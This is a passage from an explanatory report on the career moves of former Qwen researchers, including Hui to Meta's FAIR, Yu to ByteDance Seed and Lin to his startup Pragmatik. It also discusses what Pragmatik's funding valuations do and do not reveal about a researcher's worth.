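Hui became a senior research scientist at FAIR, Meta's long-standing AI research group, in January, according to Tech Buzz China's June directory entry *HUI Binyuan (惠彬原)* (2026). LatePost had also reported that he went to Meta, so the employer is fairly certain. The group is less certain because the entry is inconsistent elsewhere. It describes Hui as part of an exodus after Lin's departure but dates his own exit to January. It is unclear what he is working on at Meta.

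Yu joined ByteDance's Seed division on 12 March to lead post-training for visual models and multimodal interaction, according to gmt8press's *Exposing a thousand questions, Yu Bowen joins ByteDance* (2026). ByteDance hadn't confirmed the move when the news came out, and other reports, such as one by Digitimes, also relied on Chinese media. But Tech Buzz China still listed him in the job in June.

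At ByteDance, Yu was to stay in post-training but work on models that handle images as well as text. His doctoral research was on extracting information from text, including names that contain other names, such as "Bank of China Tower", which contains "Bank of China" and "China".

He may have joined a former colleague there. Chang Zhou, Qwen's earlier technical head, leads multimodal interaction and world models at Seed, according to his profile by Tech Buzz China (2026). World models predict how surroundings will change, for example after a robot moves. Their areas overlap, but it isn't known whether Zhou recruited Yu or supervises him. The profile isn't very reliable on details, since it credits Qwen with over 20 million derivative models, about 100 times Alibaba's own figure in February.

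### Li and the others

It is unclear where Kaixin Li went after leaving Qwen. He may have continued his PhD in Singapore, if he was still a student when he left. The younger researchers who reportedly resigned with Lin can't be traced because 36Kr didn't name them.

It is also unclear whether anyone from Qwen joined Lin. The 凤凰网 commentary says investors were backing a team from Qwen, but it names no one on the team and gives no source. Lin probably wanted to hire former colleagues, so some of the unnamed researchers could be at Pragmatik. Hui and Yu had both taken other jobs before the company existed, and there is no report that either has moved again.

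### What is a researcher like Lin worth?

Investors in Pragmatik's first round valued the company at roughly $1.76 billion, not counting about $240 million in new cash. Pragmatik had no public product or revenue, so they were paying almost entirely for Lin, his team and their plans. In March a ByteDance executive had guessed that Lin was worth at least $100 million, which now looks low.

But the executive's figure was for Lin's value to an employer, while the valuation is an estimate of what a whole company might become. An investor who thinks Pragmatik has a one in ten chance of being worth $30 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, could reasonably value it at $2 billion while expecting it to fail. The $1.76 billion is what the shares owned by Lin and his holding entities would be worth at the same price, not money he received, and some of those shares may be meant for staff.

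The $5 billion valuation is weaker evidence. At that price, a round of $20 million to $90 million buys 0.4% to 1.8% of the company, so a few investors set the valuation by buying a very small stake. They may also have known about progress that Pragmatik hadn't made public.

Lin's case is weak evidence of what other Qwen researchers could earn, because few of them had his reputation. The terms on which Meta hired Hui and ByteDance hired Yu aren't public.

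The funding doesn't explain why Lin resigned either. Investors would probably have backed him whether he had planned a company for months or left over the reorganisation and only then looked for something new. The earliest known report of fundraising talks came ten weeks after his resignation.
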